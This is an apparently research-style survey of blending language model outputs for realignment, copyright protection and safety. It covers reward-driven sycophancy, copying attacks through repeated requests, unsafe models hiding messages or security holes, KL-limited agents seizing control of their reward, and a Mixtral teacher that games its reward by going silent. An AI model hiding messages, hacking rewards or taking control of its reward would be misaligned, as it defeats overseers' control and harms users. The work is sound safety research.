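Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, applied decoding-time realignment at w = 2 to four newer models trained with DPO. On Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 45.5% to 58.0% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 26.2% to 36.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Of the two smaller models, a 3-billion-parameter Llama improved from 11.6% to 19.8%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen fell from 15.6% to 9.9%. Both smaller models did worse on AlpacaEval 2, but the paper prints identical scores for them on that test, so at least one of those rows may be a mistake.

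They also trained a single model to imitate the blend. The reference was a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the tuned model was the same model after reinforcement learning had made it more accurate and less wordy. Each blend below is a separate model trained for only 200 steps.

| Model | AIME 2024 accuracy | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens per AIME 2024 answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (w = 0) | 30.0 | 80.2 | 12,602 |
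| Imitating w = 0.5 | 38.3 | 83.7 | 10,678 |
| Tuned model (w = 1) | 37.5 | 85.2 | 8,520 |
| Imitating w = 1.5 | 41.3 | 85.2 | 8,091 |
| Imitating w = 2 | 37.5 | 85.0 | 7,441 |
| Imitating w = 5 | 31.3 | 84.0 | 6,297 |
| Imitating w = 10 | 29.6 | 81.6 | 6,004 |

Training had made the answers both shorter and more accurate. As w increases, answers keep getting shorter up to w = 10, while accuracy stops improving at about w = 1.5 and then falls. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the peak accuracy of 41.3% may be partly luck, but the decline at high w appears on both tests.

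### When the reward is flawed

Even an exact blend can only reproduce what retraining on the same reward would have done. Suppose a reference gives an honest answer 60% of the time, a flattering one 10% of the time and a poor one 30% of the time. The reward is 1 for honesty, 1.5 for flattery (because the people who compared answers liked it a little too much) and 0 for a poor answer. With β = 1, the exact blend gives these probabilities:

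| Mixing weight | Honest | Flattering | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| w = 1 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| w = 2 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| w = 4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.004 |

At first, raising w mostly removes poor answers, so the model seems to improve. Once few of those remain, raising it further replaces honest answers with flattering ones. A developer who measured only the share of poor answers would see improvement throughout.

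*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives an exact formula for this effect. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer has the unwanted trait and 0 if it doesn't. With w included, the formula is

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_w}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(g,\,e^{wr/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{wr/\beta}\right]}$$

The trait becomes more common than in the reference if the reference's answers that show it have a higher e^(wr/β) on average than those that don't. As w rises, these averages depend increasingly on the highest-scoring answers. The covariance between the trait and e^(wr/β) is close to zero if the reference almost always or almost never shows the trait, so a reference model that sticks to the facts whatever the user thinks has little flattery to amplify.

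The summariser rewarded for length is a real example. As w rose, both the blended and the retrained models got better at hitting the target length, but PaLM 2 rated their summaries as worse. Blending correctly predicted both effects of retraining.

A learned reward can also miss abilities that nobody tested for. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, trained one extra layer at the bottom of a model with DPO, then blended the logits computed with and without it. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5:

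| Mixing weight | Arena-Hard win rate | School mathematics | Second turn of a conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 8.3 | 82.2 | 7.0 |
| w = 0.5 | 30.5 | 77.8 | 7.5 |
| w = 1 | 45.1 | 72.7 | 6.7 |
| w = 1.5 | 50.8 | 69.0 | 5.9 |
| w = 2 | 50.3 | 65.5 | 5.6 |

Zhu, Xie and colleagues attribute the drop in the last column to the preference data, which contained only single-turn exchanges. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also reports that a log-ratio is often less reliable on unfamiliar answers than a reward model trained for the purpose. This is a reason to be careful with w above 1, which relies more heavily on the log-ratio.

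Interpolation reverses part of the damage but also loses some of the benefit. At w = 0.5, the Qwen model regained about half of the mathematics score it had lost and kept 60% of its improvement on Arena-Hard.

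## Can a model trained on cleaner data stop a stronger one from copying?

The case for interpolation is clearest for memorised text, because a model that wasn't trained on a novel is extremely unlikely to continue its opening line word for word. But a rare fact looks much like a memorised sentence, since in both cases the strong model gives a high probability to a token that the reference model gives a low one.

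### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turned this idea into a mathematical definition. For each copyrighted work, they imagine a safe model trained without access to that work. A model is near access-free at level k if, for every prompt and every work, its output distribution diverges from the safe model's by at most k. The strictest version measures divergence by the largest log-ratio between the two models' probabilities for any single output. With k in nats, the probability of any event E then satisfies

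$$p(E)\le e^{k}\,p_{\text{safe}}(E)$$

Let E be the event that the output closely resembles a particular work. The safe model would almost never produce such an output by accident, so the protected model would rarely do so either, as long as k is not too large. The definition deliberately allows copying from the prompt. If a user pastes in a poem and asks for it back, the safe model would repeat it, so the protected model can too.

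Training a separate safe model for every work would be far too expensive. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data in two, so that each work appears in only one half, and train a model on each half, so one of the two models has never seen a given work. The final model gives each output either the smaller of the two models' probabilities or their geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1. The geometric mean is the output blend at w = 0.5.

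Suppose each model outputs its own memorised work half the time and otherwise writes ordinary text, and neither can produce the other's memorised work. Each memorised work has probability zero under one of the models, so both rules remove it completely. Ordinary texts become twice as probable, which gives k = log 2, or 0.69 nats. In general, k grows with the two models' disagreement about the prompt, rather than being chosen in advance.

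### Keeping track of the text so far

That example treats a whole text as one output, which isn't practical for a language model. Taking the geometric mean at each token instead often fails to prevent copying. Once the text has entered a memorised passage, one model assigns almost all its probability to each next token in the passage. The other model, which has the passage so far as context, may give that token enough probability for the blended model to produce it.

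Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, proposed CP-Fuse, which adjusts the two models' weights as the text grows. If the first model gave the text so far a higher probability than the second did, the second gets more weight for the next token. CP-Fuse aims for weights that make the expected log-probability of the text, including the new token, equal under both models. If it can't achieve that, the token comes only from the model that has had less influence so far. The method works without information about which model is safe for a given passage, but only if at least one of the models wasn't trained on that passage.

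To test this, they fine-tuned pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on separate halves of several datasets. Each model made 50 passes over its half, enough to memorise much of it. The table gives the average length, in characters, of exact matches with the first half in the worst 5% of cases.

| Training text | Model trained on it | Token-by-token mean | CP-Fuse | Model trained on the other half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
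| Python solutions | 1,470 | 273 | 70 | 43 |
| Mathematics abstracts | 1,398 | 342 | 56 | 42 |
| Short stories | 1,316 | 37 | 28 | 26 |

CP-Fuse comes fairly close to the model that wasn't trained on the text. It also solved 47% of the problems in one programming test, against 43% and 42% for the two models it combines. A filter that blocks any ten-token sequence found in the training data solved only 32%. The filter sometimes prevented a match by changing a variable's name halfway through a program, which broke the code.

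### Anchored decoding

CP-Fuse suits a developer who can control the training data of both models. He et al. instead start with a strong, already trained model whose training history is unknown, and add a reference model they know to be clean. They trained this reference model, TinyComma 1.8B, on 169.5 billion tokens of public-domain and openly licensed text. It shares a vocabulary with Meta's Llama 3.1, so the two models' predictions can be blended directly.

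At each token, anchored decoding looks for the distribution p closest to the strong model's that stays within a budget of k_t nats from the reference:

$$\min_p\ \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{strong}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}})\le k_t$$

The standard way to solve such a problem is to put a price λ on the constrained quantity and minimise the sum KL(p‖p_strong) + λ KL(p‖p_ref). Setting the derivative for each token's probability to zero, with a constant to make the probabilities add up to 1, gives

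$$\log p-\log p_{\text{strong}}+\lambda\,(\log p-\log p_{\text{ref}})=\text{constant}$$

Collecting the log p terms and dividing by 1 + λ gives

$$\log p=\frac{1}{1+\lambda}\log p_{\text{strong}}+\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}\log p_{\text{ref}}+\text{constant}$$

This is the geometric mixture with w = 1/(1 + λ), so the budget determines w separately at every token. If the strong model's divergence from the reference is already within the budget, then λ = 0 and w = 1, and the strong model's prediction is used unchanged. If the budget is zero, then w = 0 and the reference's prediction is used instead. Between these cases, the divergence rises steadily with w, so a short numerical search finds the w at which it equals the budget.

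In the earlier example of a memorised token, the strong model's prediction diverges from the weak model's by 3.74 nats. Limiting this divergence to 1 nat gives w = 0.46 and lowers the token's probability from 0.98 to 0.43.

A fixed budget at every token would waste most of its allowance, because the two models usually agree. Anchored decoding carries the unspent part forward. With an allowance of k nats per token, the budget for token t (counting from zero) is

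$$k_t=\max\Big(0,\ (t+1)\,k-\text{nats spent so far}-\text{prefix debt}\Big)$$

The last term is a penalty for suspicious prompts. For each token of the prompt, the software computes the log-ratio of its probability under the strong model to its probability under the reference. The prefix debt is the average of the five largest positive values. A prompt taken from a famous novel tends to contain a few tokens to which only the strong model assigned a high probability, so generation starts with a debt. With k = 1 and a debt of 3 nats, the reference generates the first three tokens alone, and the fourth has a budget of 1 nat. If that token uses only 0.2 nats, the fifth has a budget of 1.8.

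The debt makes sense because copying tends to start early. When He and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B continue passages from novels, most of the copied stretches began near the start of the continuation. Removing the debt made the trade-off between copying and quality slightly worse. The trade-off also got worse when every token had the same budget, with nothing carried forward, and when the strong model could use the whole budget freely until it ran out.

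### Results on novels and biographies

In the main test, the models continued excerpts from 16 novels still under copyright, and the continuations were compared with the real text on six measures. A separate language model graded their fluency from 1 to 5. The models also wrote biographies of 183 people, and their factuality score is the share of claims that web searches supported.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 70B anchored by TinyComma 1.8B. The third column averages the six copying measures, scaled so that 0% means as much copying as Llama alone and 100% means as little as TinyComma. TokenSwap, the best competing method that uses two models, takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" from the small model and all others from the large one.

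| Method | Longest copied run (words) | Copying gap closed | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 10.7 | 0% | 0.52 | 4.04 |
| TinyComma 1.8B alone | 1.7 | 100% | 0.09 | 3.02 |
| CP-Fuse | 2.3 | 97% | 0.20 | 3.21 |
| TokenSwap | 2.6 | 93% | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored, k = 1 | 1.7 | almost 100% | 0.43 | 3.77 |
| Anchored, k = 2 | 1.9 | 98% | 0.52 | 3.93 |
| Anchored, k = 5 | 3.5 | 80% | 0.53 | 4.02 |
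| Anchored, k = 10 | 5.8 | 55% | 0.54 | 4.02 |

He and colleagues call a setting high-protection if it closes at least 75% of the gap, and they compare each method's best scores among those settings. Anchored decoding does best at k = 5, scoring 0.53 for factuality and 4.02 for fluency, compared with TokenSwap's 0.44 and 3.77. This comparison slightly favours anchored decoding, since TokenSwap copied less than the k = 5 blend did. But at k = 2, anchored decoding beats TokenSwap on copying, factuality and fluency. CP-Fuse does badly partly because it was designed for two equally capable models, and one of the two used here is very weak.

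Surprisingly little of TinyComma's weakness carries over to the blend. On a programming test, TinyComma solved 1.8% of the problems, Llama solved 50.6%, and the blend at k = 1.5 solved 48.8%. An allowance of 1.5 nats per token is generous when the models mostly agree, so the blend can usually write ordinary code as Llama would.

A small budget k reduces accuracy more for rare facts than for common ones. When prompted for a biography of the South Korean singer IU, TinyComma described an American man. The blend gave her birthplace as Los Angeles at k = 0.5, and as Seoul only at k = 1. As k rose, factual accuracy recovered more slowly for obscure people than for famous ones.

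Anchored decoding took about 1.1 times as long per token as Llama alone, since TinyComma adds only 2.6% to the arithmetic. In five further pairs, the two models had different vocabularies, so He and colleagues used Hayase and colleagues' method to blend them one byte at a time. Anchored decoding again had the best trade-off in every pair, but some pairs had little copying to remove. For example, the longest run that Llama 4 Scout copied averaged 2.4 words, compared with about 1.5 for either clean reference. Computing the prefix debt byte by byte also delayed the start of each answer by more than three seconds.

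Most of these tests measure copied wording. In a small experiment on story writing, anchored decoding also reduced the reuse of a novel's characters, but the study did not include requests to translate a protected chapter.

### What does the budget guarantee?

The per-token budgets add up to K = k × T nats for a text of up to T tokens. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the divergence of the blend from the reference over whole texts is the sum of the per-token divergences, averaged over texts the blend might write, so it can't exceed K. He and colleagues present this bound as a form of near access-freeness that uses KL divergence instead of the largest log-ratio.

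What matters to an author, though, is the probability that a particular passage comes out. Let E be that event, and write a for its probability under the blend and b for its probability under the reference. Reducing every text to a yes or no, depending on whether it contains the passage, can only lower the divergence, so

$$K\ \ge\ a\log\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The terms a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a) are never below −log 2, and −(1 − a) log(1 − b) is never negative. Dropping the second and replacing the first by its minimum leaves K ≥ a log(1/b) − log 2, or

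$$p(E)\ \le\ \frac{K+\log 2}{\log\big(1/p_{\text{ref}}(E)\big)}$$

This is a weak bound. With a budget of 1 nat per token over 200 tokens, the blend may produce a passage to which the reference gives a probability of e^−300 with a probability of up to 200.7/300, or about 0.67. A model that reproduced the passage two thirds of the time and otherwise behaved exactly like the reference would stay within the budget, because KL divergence averages a very large departure on some texts with none on the others.

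If K instead limited the largest log-ratio, as in the strictest version of near access-freeness, the same value of K would allow a recitation probability of at most e^200 × e^−300 = e^−100. Vyas and colleagues give a version of this bound for KL divergence, but it also assumes that the log-ratio is rarely far from its average. The model that recites two thirds of the time violates that assumption.

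Anchored decoding is safer than the averaged bound suggests, because its rule for carrying budget forward limits the nats spent on every text, not just on average. Reciting the whole passage with certainty would cost 300 nats, which the rule forbids. How much this helps depends on where the surprising tokens are:

- If all 200 tokens have the same probability under the reference, about 0.22 each, then spending 1 nat on each can raise them only to 0.885. The chance of a complete copy is at most about e^−24.
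- If 20 tokens account for all the surprise, the limit is about 1 in 1,000.
- If a single token accounts for all of it, the limit is 0.67 again.

Real prose is much closer to the first case. Memorising text also doesn't lead a language model to save its budget for one improbable passage, although optimising a reward might lead an agent to do so.

Carrying unused budget forward creates a different weakness. If the models agree completely for the first 100 tokens, the blend has 100 unused nats. It could then reproduce the next 100 tokens of a memorised passage without restriction, using 1.5 nats per token, and stay within its total budget of 200. The method works well on novels partly because copying usually starts early, before much budget has built up.

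The larger problem is that the best results come from a much bigger budget. At k = 5, K is 1,000 nats over 200 tokens, and the bound for the passage above exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out. The bound falls below 1 only when the reference gives the passage's tokens a typical probability below 1 in 148. The drop in copying at this setting is therefore an experimental finding that the guarantee doesn't explain.

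The early tokens probably explain much of it. Once the first few tokens differ from the book, the strong model is much less likely to return to the book's text. One prompt came from Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch* and stopped in the middle of a sentence about church clocks. On its own, Llama continued with the novel's words. At every setting shown from k = 1 to k = 10, the blend ended the sentence with a full stop, as TinyComma did, and then wrote something different. At k = 15, the blend copied the novel.

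He and colleagues also tried the stricter kind of budget, which limits the log-ratio at every token. The solution then scales up the strong model's probabilities but caps each one at e^(k_t) times the reference's, instead of taking a geometric mixture. In the example of the memorised token, a budget of 1 nat caps its probability at 0.02 × e ≈ 0.05, compared with 0.43 under the KL budget. The stricter version had a better trade-off between copying and fluency but a worse one between copying and factuality. He and colleagues kept KL divergence as the default because courts judge overall similarity, which in their view makes a limit on every token too restrictive.

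### Copying despite near access-freeness

Even the strictest version of near access-freeness does not fully prevent copying, because it covers only one answer to one prompt. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2026) proves that a model can satisfy this version and still let a user extract its training data word for word.

The first proof concerns the method with two halves. Suppose the training procedure also builds an index, so that a prompt describing a work's ideas retrieves the work. Copyright doesn't protect ideas, so a user who describes them has done nothing wrong. The model trained on the half containing the work gives it a probability of 1 and every other text a probability of zero. The other model gives the work a tiny but nonzero probability. The smaller of the two probabilities is then zero for every text except the work, so rescaling raises the work's probability to 1.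 Using the geometric mean fails in the same way. This doesn't contradict Vyas and colleagues' theorem, because k is enormous for that prompt, but a user has no way to know that.

Fixing k in advance closes this gap. Anchored decoding does this, and would fall back on the reference if the strong model would produce only one text and that text exceeded the budget. Cohen's second proof shows that a fixed k is still not enough. In its example, the safe model answers every prompt with a coin flip, and the other model answers the prompt "37" with the 37th bit of its training data. The coin would give the same answer half the time, so the log-ratio for each answer is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, but a user who asks for every position in turn recovers the entire dataset.

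A smaller k only slows this down. At a tenth of that value, the model can give the correct bit 53.6% of the time, and about 1,800 repetitions are enough to identify the bit with 99% confidence.

Nobody would build such a model on purpose, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may protect well in many natural settings. But repeated requests are a realistic concern. Cohen describes how Li, Shen and Kawaguchi attacked an image generator by requesting many images and keeping the one closest to a protected picture. This raised the chance of infringement from 0.40% to 13.64%, although they had changed the protection method somewhat. Anchored decoding has a similar limitation because its budget resets with every request, so a user who asks for a book in short pieces gets a new budget for each piece.

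There is also a legal objection. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, whom Cohen cites, point out that defendants can't escape liability by showing that they would have copied the same text from somewhere else. On this view, closeness to a safe model helps only by making similar outputs rare.

Cohen's replacement, clean-room protection, covers everything a user does with a model, over any number of prompts. Cohen compares this with what the same user would do with a model trained on the same data, minus one copyrighted work and everything derived from it. Cohen calls the user blameless if they would copy with probability at most β in that setting. The training procedure must ensure that every blameless user copies with probability at most κ when using the real model.

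Cohen proves that two conditions together are sufficient. The first is differentially private training, which adds enough randomness that including or removing one item changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. The second is a "golden" dataset, in which at most one item derives from any copyrighted work. A novel and a review that quotes it at length could not both be included. If the dataset draws on N copyrighted works, the guarantee is

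$$\kappa=(e^{\varepsilon}N+1)\,\beta+N\delta$$

These conditions are hard to meet. With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and δ = 0, keeping κ at 10% requires a β of about 3 in a billion. Cohen gives roughly one in a million for this case, which doesn't match the formula. Cohen guesses that a careful user could achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, but nobody, including the user, can check this.

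Cohen thinks it is possible, though expensive, to assemble a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items, but calls assembling one large enough to train a general language model from scratch "hopeless". Fine-tuning is therefore the more realistic use. Openly licensed data, such as TinyComma's, isn't automatically golden, because blog posts and forum threads can contain passages from protected books.

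## Does staying close to a trusted reference guarantee safe behaviour?

Staying close to a reference keeps a model safe if the reference almost never misbehaves. To prevent copying from a book, developers can arrange this by leaving the book out of the reference's training data. For most other harms, nobody can be sure which model to trust. The reference is also usually trained to imitate trustworthy people, and such a model gives some probability to things those people would never do.

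### Sampling by consensus

One response is to use several models and assume only that some are safe, without knowing which. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) consider harms that nobody can find by inspecting the output. For example, a model can hide a secret message in an ordinary-looking image, or a security hole in a long program. But the model that hid the message gives that exact image a much higher probability than other models do.

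Their algorithm takes k models, the number s of those models that the developer assumes are safe, and a maximum number of rounds R. Each round goes as follows.

1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it write a complete output.
2. Compute the probability of that output under all k models.
3. Accept the output with probability equal to the mean of its s smallest probabilities divided by the mean of all k.
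4. If the output fails, start again. After R failures, give no answer.

Suppose three models give a harmful output probabilities of 0.9, 0.001 and 0.001, and s = 2. The mean of the two smallest is 0.001 and the mean of all three is 0.301, so the algorithm accepts this output with probability 0.001/0.301, or about 0.3%. A randomly chosen model produces it 30.1% of the time, so one round produces and accepts it with probability 0.301 × 0.0033 = 0.001, the same rate as the two safe models. The geometric mean of the three probabilities is nearly 0.01, so a geometric mixture would make the output about ten times as likely, even before rescaling.

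The same cancellation happens for every output. In one round, the algorithm returns it with probability equal to the mean of its s smallest probabilities, which can't exceed its mean probability under the safe models, whichever those are. Adding this up over R rounds gives the safety theorem. For any set U of harmful outputs, the probability q(U) of returning one of them satisfies

$$q(U)\ \le\ R\cdot\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(U)$$

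where p₍ᵢ₎(U) is the i-th smallest of the models' probabilities of producing something in U. Nobody has to list what U contains, and the other k − s models can behave in any way at all. In the example, ten rounds keep the risk at or below 1%. The same argument limits hidden messages. With R = 10, someone who controls the unsafe models can smuggle out at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, in each answer.

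The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes gives no answer. Let Z be the sum, over all possible outputs, of the mean of the s smallest probabilities the models give that output. Each round succeeds with probability Z, and the algorithm abstains if all R rounds fail, which happens with probability (1 − Z)^R. If most of the models are safe, Z is at least the safe models' overlap divided by s. The overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability any safe model gives that output, so it is 1 for identical models and 0 for models with no outputs in common.

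If two of three models are safe and the overlap is 0.2, the algorithm abstains at most 35% of the time after 10 rounds and at most 10% after 22. The upper limit on risk rises in proportion to the number of rounds. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on both the abstention rate and the worst-case risk.

They tried the algorithm on images from Janus-Pro, a 7-billion-parameter model. Two of the three sources were the ordinary model, and the third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in each image. Choosing a source at random would return a tampered image a third of the time. Consensus sampling returned none in 30 trials. It abstained in 37% of trials with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. This was an easy test, because the two safe sources were the same model and so overlapped completely. The theory predicts an abstention rate of 50% with one round,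 halving with each extra round, and the results fit this reasonably well for so few trials.

### When safe models disagree

Overlap is much harder to get in long texts. Suppose two safe models differ only in that one picks the first of two synonyms 60% of the time and the other picks it 40% of the time. Their overlap is 0.8 for a single choice, about 0.04 after 100 independent choices, and below one in 100,000 after 500, even though no reader would mind which model's text they got. In practice, overlap may fall more slowly, because a good model tends to continue with whatever spelling or punctuation the text has already used, so its later choices depend on its earlier ones. The method is better suited to short answers, especially decisions between two options.

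Kalai and colleagues suggest increasing the overlap with a small model that is too weak to hide anything. The small model would write the text, and larger models could give it short hints or check its finished answer. The researchers have not tested this.

The safe models must also fail on different prompts. A prompt that gets around one model's safety training often works on others, and consensus sampling gives little protection if all of them would comply. Models often share ordinary errors too. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested panels of four models from different developers and reported that unanimous answers were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, but only 76.9% on a set of hard science questions and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge.

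As with near access-freeness, the guarantee covers a single prompt, and both risk and leaked information can build up over many.

### Always giving an answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes reliable consensus sampling, which never abstains. After R failures, it selects up to s of the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance. For each selected output, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models assigned to that output, then returns the output with the highest total.

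This adds a term to the limit on risk:

$$q(U)\ \le\ R\cdot\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}p_{(i)}(U)+(1-Z)^{R}\,\rho(U)$$

Here ρ(U) is the probability that the fallback returns something harmful. The new term is small only if the models overlap enough, though the paper treats it as negligible. If Z is one in a million and R = 100, the fallback chooses 99.99% of the answers, and the theorem puts no useful limit on ρ(U). The fallback can also favour harmful outputs. In the three-model example with R = 2, if a harmful output were rejected, the fallback would usually choose it, because one model gives it a probability of 0.9 and most long outputs have tiny probabilities under every model.

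The experiments simulated the unsafe models by altering the probabilities of safe ones. The table shows where the final answers came from, in percent.

| | Consensus sampling | Reliable version | Consensus sampling, unsafe models colluding | Reliable version, unsafe models colluding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 20.4 | 82.9 | 1.5 | 67.9 |
| Unsafe model | 7.8 | 17.1 | 15.6 | 32.1 |
| No answer | 71.8 | 0 | 83.0 | 0 |

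When the reliable version answers, it is more likely than the original to use a safe model. But it returns about twice as many outputs from unsafe models. An output from an unsafe model isn't necessarily harmful, so these figures don't measure harm directly. The original is still the better choice when a missing answer is a minor problem and a harmful answer is a serious one.

### Close to the imitator, far from the person

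Both versions assume that some of the models are safe. Reward training with a KL penalty relies on a similar assumption about a single reference, the starting model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this penalty as the most common way to keep a learned reward accurate. The starting model has mostly learned to predict human writing, so the hope is that a model close to it will also behave much as people do.

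Michael Cohen (not the Cohen who proposed clean-room protection), Bengio and colleagues show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) why staying close to a trusted reference can fail to guarantee safe behaviour. The first problem is that KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Even if A is close to B and B is close to C, the divergence between A and C can be infinite.

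Suppose a trusted engineer never deletes the backups, and an imitator trained on the engineer's work deletes them with probability 0.5%. The engineer's divergence from the imitator is −log 0.995, or 0.005 nats, so the imitator appears to match the engineer closely. An agent identical to the imitator has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the engineer, because the agent sometimes does something the engineer never does. If the agent is allowed to diverge from the imitator by up to 1 nat and has a reason to delete the backups, it can delete them 30% of the time.

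The mismatch comes from the direction in which training measures error. Training penalises an imitator heavily for ruling out something the person did, but very little for giving a small probability to something the person never does.

### Little constraint in new situations

A better imitator would not necessarily solve this, because the main theorem applies even to an ideal one. This imitator is a Bayesian predictor that considers every computer program that might describe how the trusted people act. It initially gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^−n, so simpler programs count for more, and then updates the weights using people's observed actions. No computer can run this scheme, called Solomonoff induction, exactly, but it is a standard model of very careful, open-minded prediction.

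Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Let ξ be the imitator and U the utility function the agent maximises, such as its total reward. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, and let v be any value below the best the agent could achieve. The theorem states that some policy π achieves more than v from that point on and satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\ \le\ \Delta\log 2,\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))+d$$

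where h is the history so far and d is a constant covering the code for the search and a few if-statements. In words, once something simple and unprecedented happens, the agent can pursue nearly the maximum reward at a limited cost in KL divergence, however well the people behaved. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which is also true but gives a looser limit.)

The proof works by building hypotheses that no past data could have ruled out.

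1. Take any program that might describe the people. Write a second program that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to maximising U.
2. The second program needs at most Δ extra bits, so its starting weight is at least 2^−Δ times the first one's.
3. Before E happens, the two programs make the same predictions, so nothing the imitator observes can change the ratio of their weights.
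4. The same is true of every program. When E happens, at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight is therefore on programs that predict the people will start maximising U.
5. The imitator then gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the maximising policy gives it. The log-ratio can't exceed Δ bits, or Δ log 2 nats.

The agent incurs this divergence only once, because the limit covers everything it does afterwards. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the divergence would be at most 693 nats, which is less than 0.001 nats per token over a million tokens. The agent can also imitate people until E happens and save its permitted divergence for that moment.

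The result is alarming only if obtaining nearly maximal reward is bad. Cohen and colleagues think it often would be. If an agent could permanently secure the highest possible reward only by taking control of the system that issues it, the theorem would cover a policy that does so. They also assume that the agent is capable enough to find such a policy.

Limiting a different measure of distance instead of KL divergence could be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two policies give to the same set of outcomes. A limit of 0.01 on this distance would let an agent move 1% of its probability to the highest-reward action, even if the trusted person would never take it. A limit on KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the reference gives a probability of exactly zero.

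### Why more data barely helps

The amount of training data doesn't appear in the theorem. More data matters only because more simple events will already have occurred in it, so the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe, which raises K(E). Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event of an adult's past month with the simplest new event of a baby's second month. The adult's would take longer to describe, but perhaps not by much.

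They prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof needs only one kind of event, reaching a particular time step. Most large numbers take many digits to write, but some, such as 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, have very short descriptions. However much time has passed, there is always a later step with a description that is short for its size. The KL budget that is certain to be too small for the agent's trick therefore hardly increases as the amount of data grows.

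Under the proof, that step could come far in the future, possibly long after someone has switched the agent off. The argument therefore matters in practice only if simple new events are common. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unfamiliar road conditions despite enormous training sets.

### A teacher who stops talking

They then tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a conversation, and unmodified Mixtral served as both the student and the reference. Reinforcement learning rewarded the teacher when a separate classifier judged the student's replies to be positive in tone. The agent's design prevented it from exceeding a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

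With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent. The student then gave empty replies too, and the classifier scored each one a neutral 0.5, so many quick replies added up to a high reward. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more replies. With 10 nats, it couldn't fully enforce silence, but it used nearly all its budget trying.

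GPT-3.5 compared pairs of conversations. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the teacher with less freedom to pursue reward.

| Comparison | Better | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified Mixtral against the 10-nat teacher | 84.7 | 71.0 |
| Unmodified Mixtral against the 20-nat teacher | 88.7 | 96.0 |
| 10-nat teacher against the 20-nat teacher | 82.3 | 85.7 |

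Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the total budget fixed halved the budget per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20, although a smaller budget per token might be expected to bring the teacher closer to normal.

The result is good evidence for one part of the theory, that an agent can get a predictive model to expect a simple behaviour that people rarely show, and then continue that behaviour while adding little KL divergence from the model. An agent that always stays silent could be within 10 nats of real conversations only if the teacher always stayed silent in at least 1 in 22,000 of them, which seems unlikely.

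The experiment is weaker evidence for the rest. The theorem relies on the reward-maximising policy being simple because a short program can search for it, but silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge. The agent also didn't wait for an unprecedented event. Language models tend to continue any repeated pattern, so the low penalty for further silence may partly reflect this tendency, which contrastive decoding was designed to fix, rather than careful uncertainty about what a human teacher would do.

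### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with the pessimistic one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). It keeps a set of leading hypotheses about the person. A hypothesis is in the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all more probable ones. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the person what to do.

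In this invented example, an unfamiliar event has just happened, and the third hypothesis predicts that the person will now start maximising reward.

| | Reply | Wait | Seize control | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| Pessimistic, using 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
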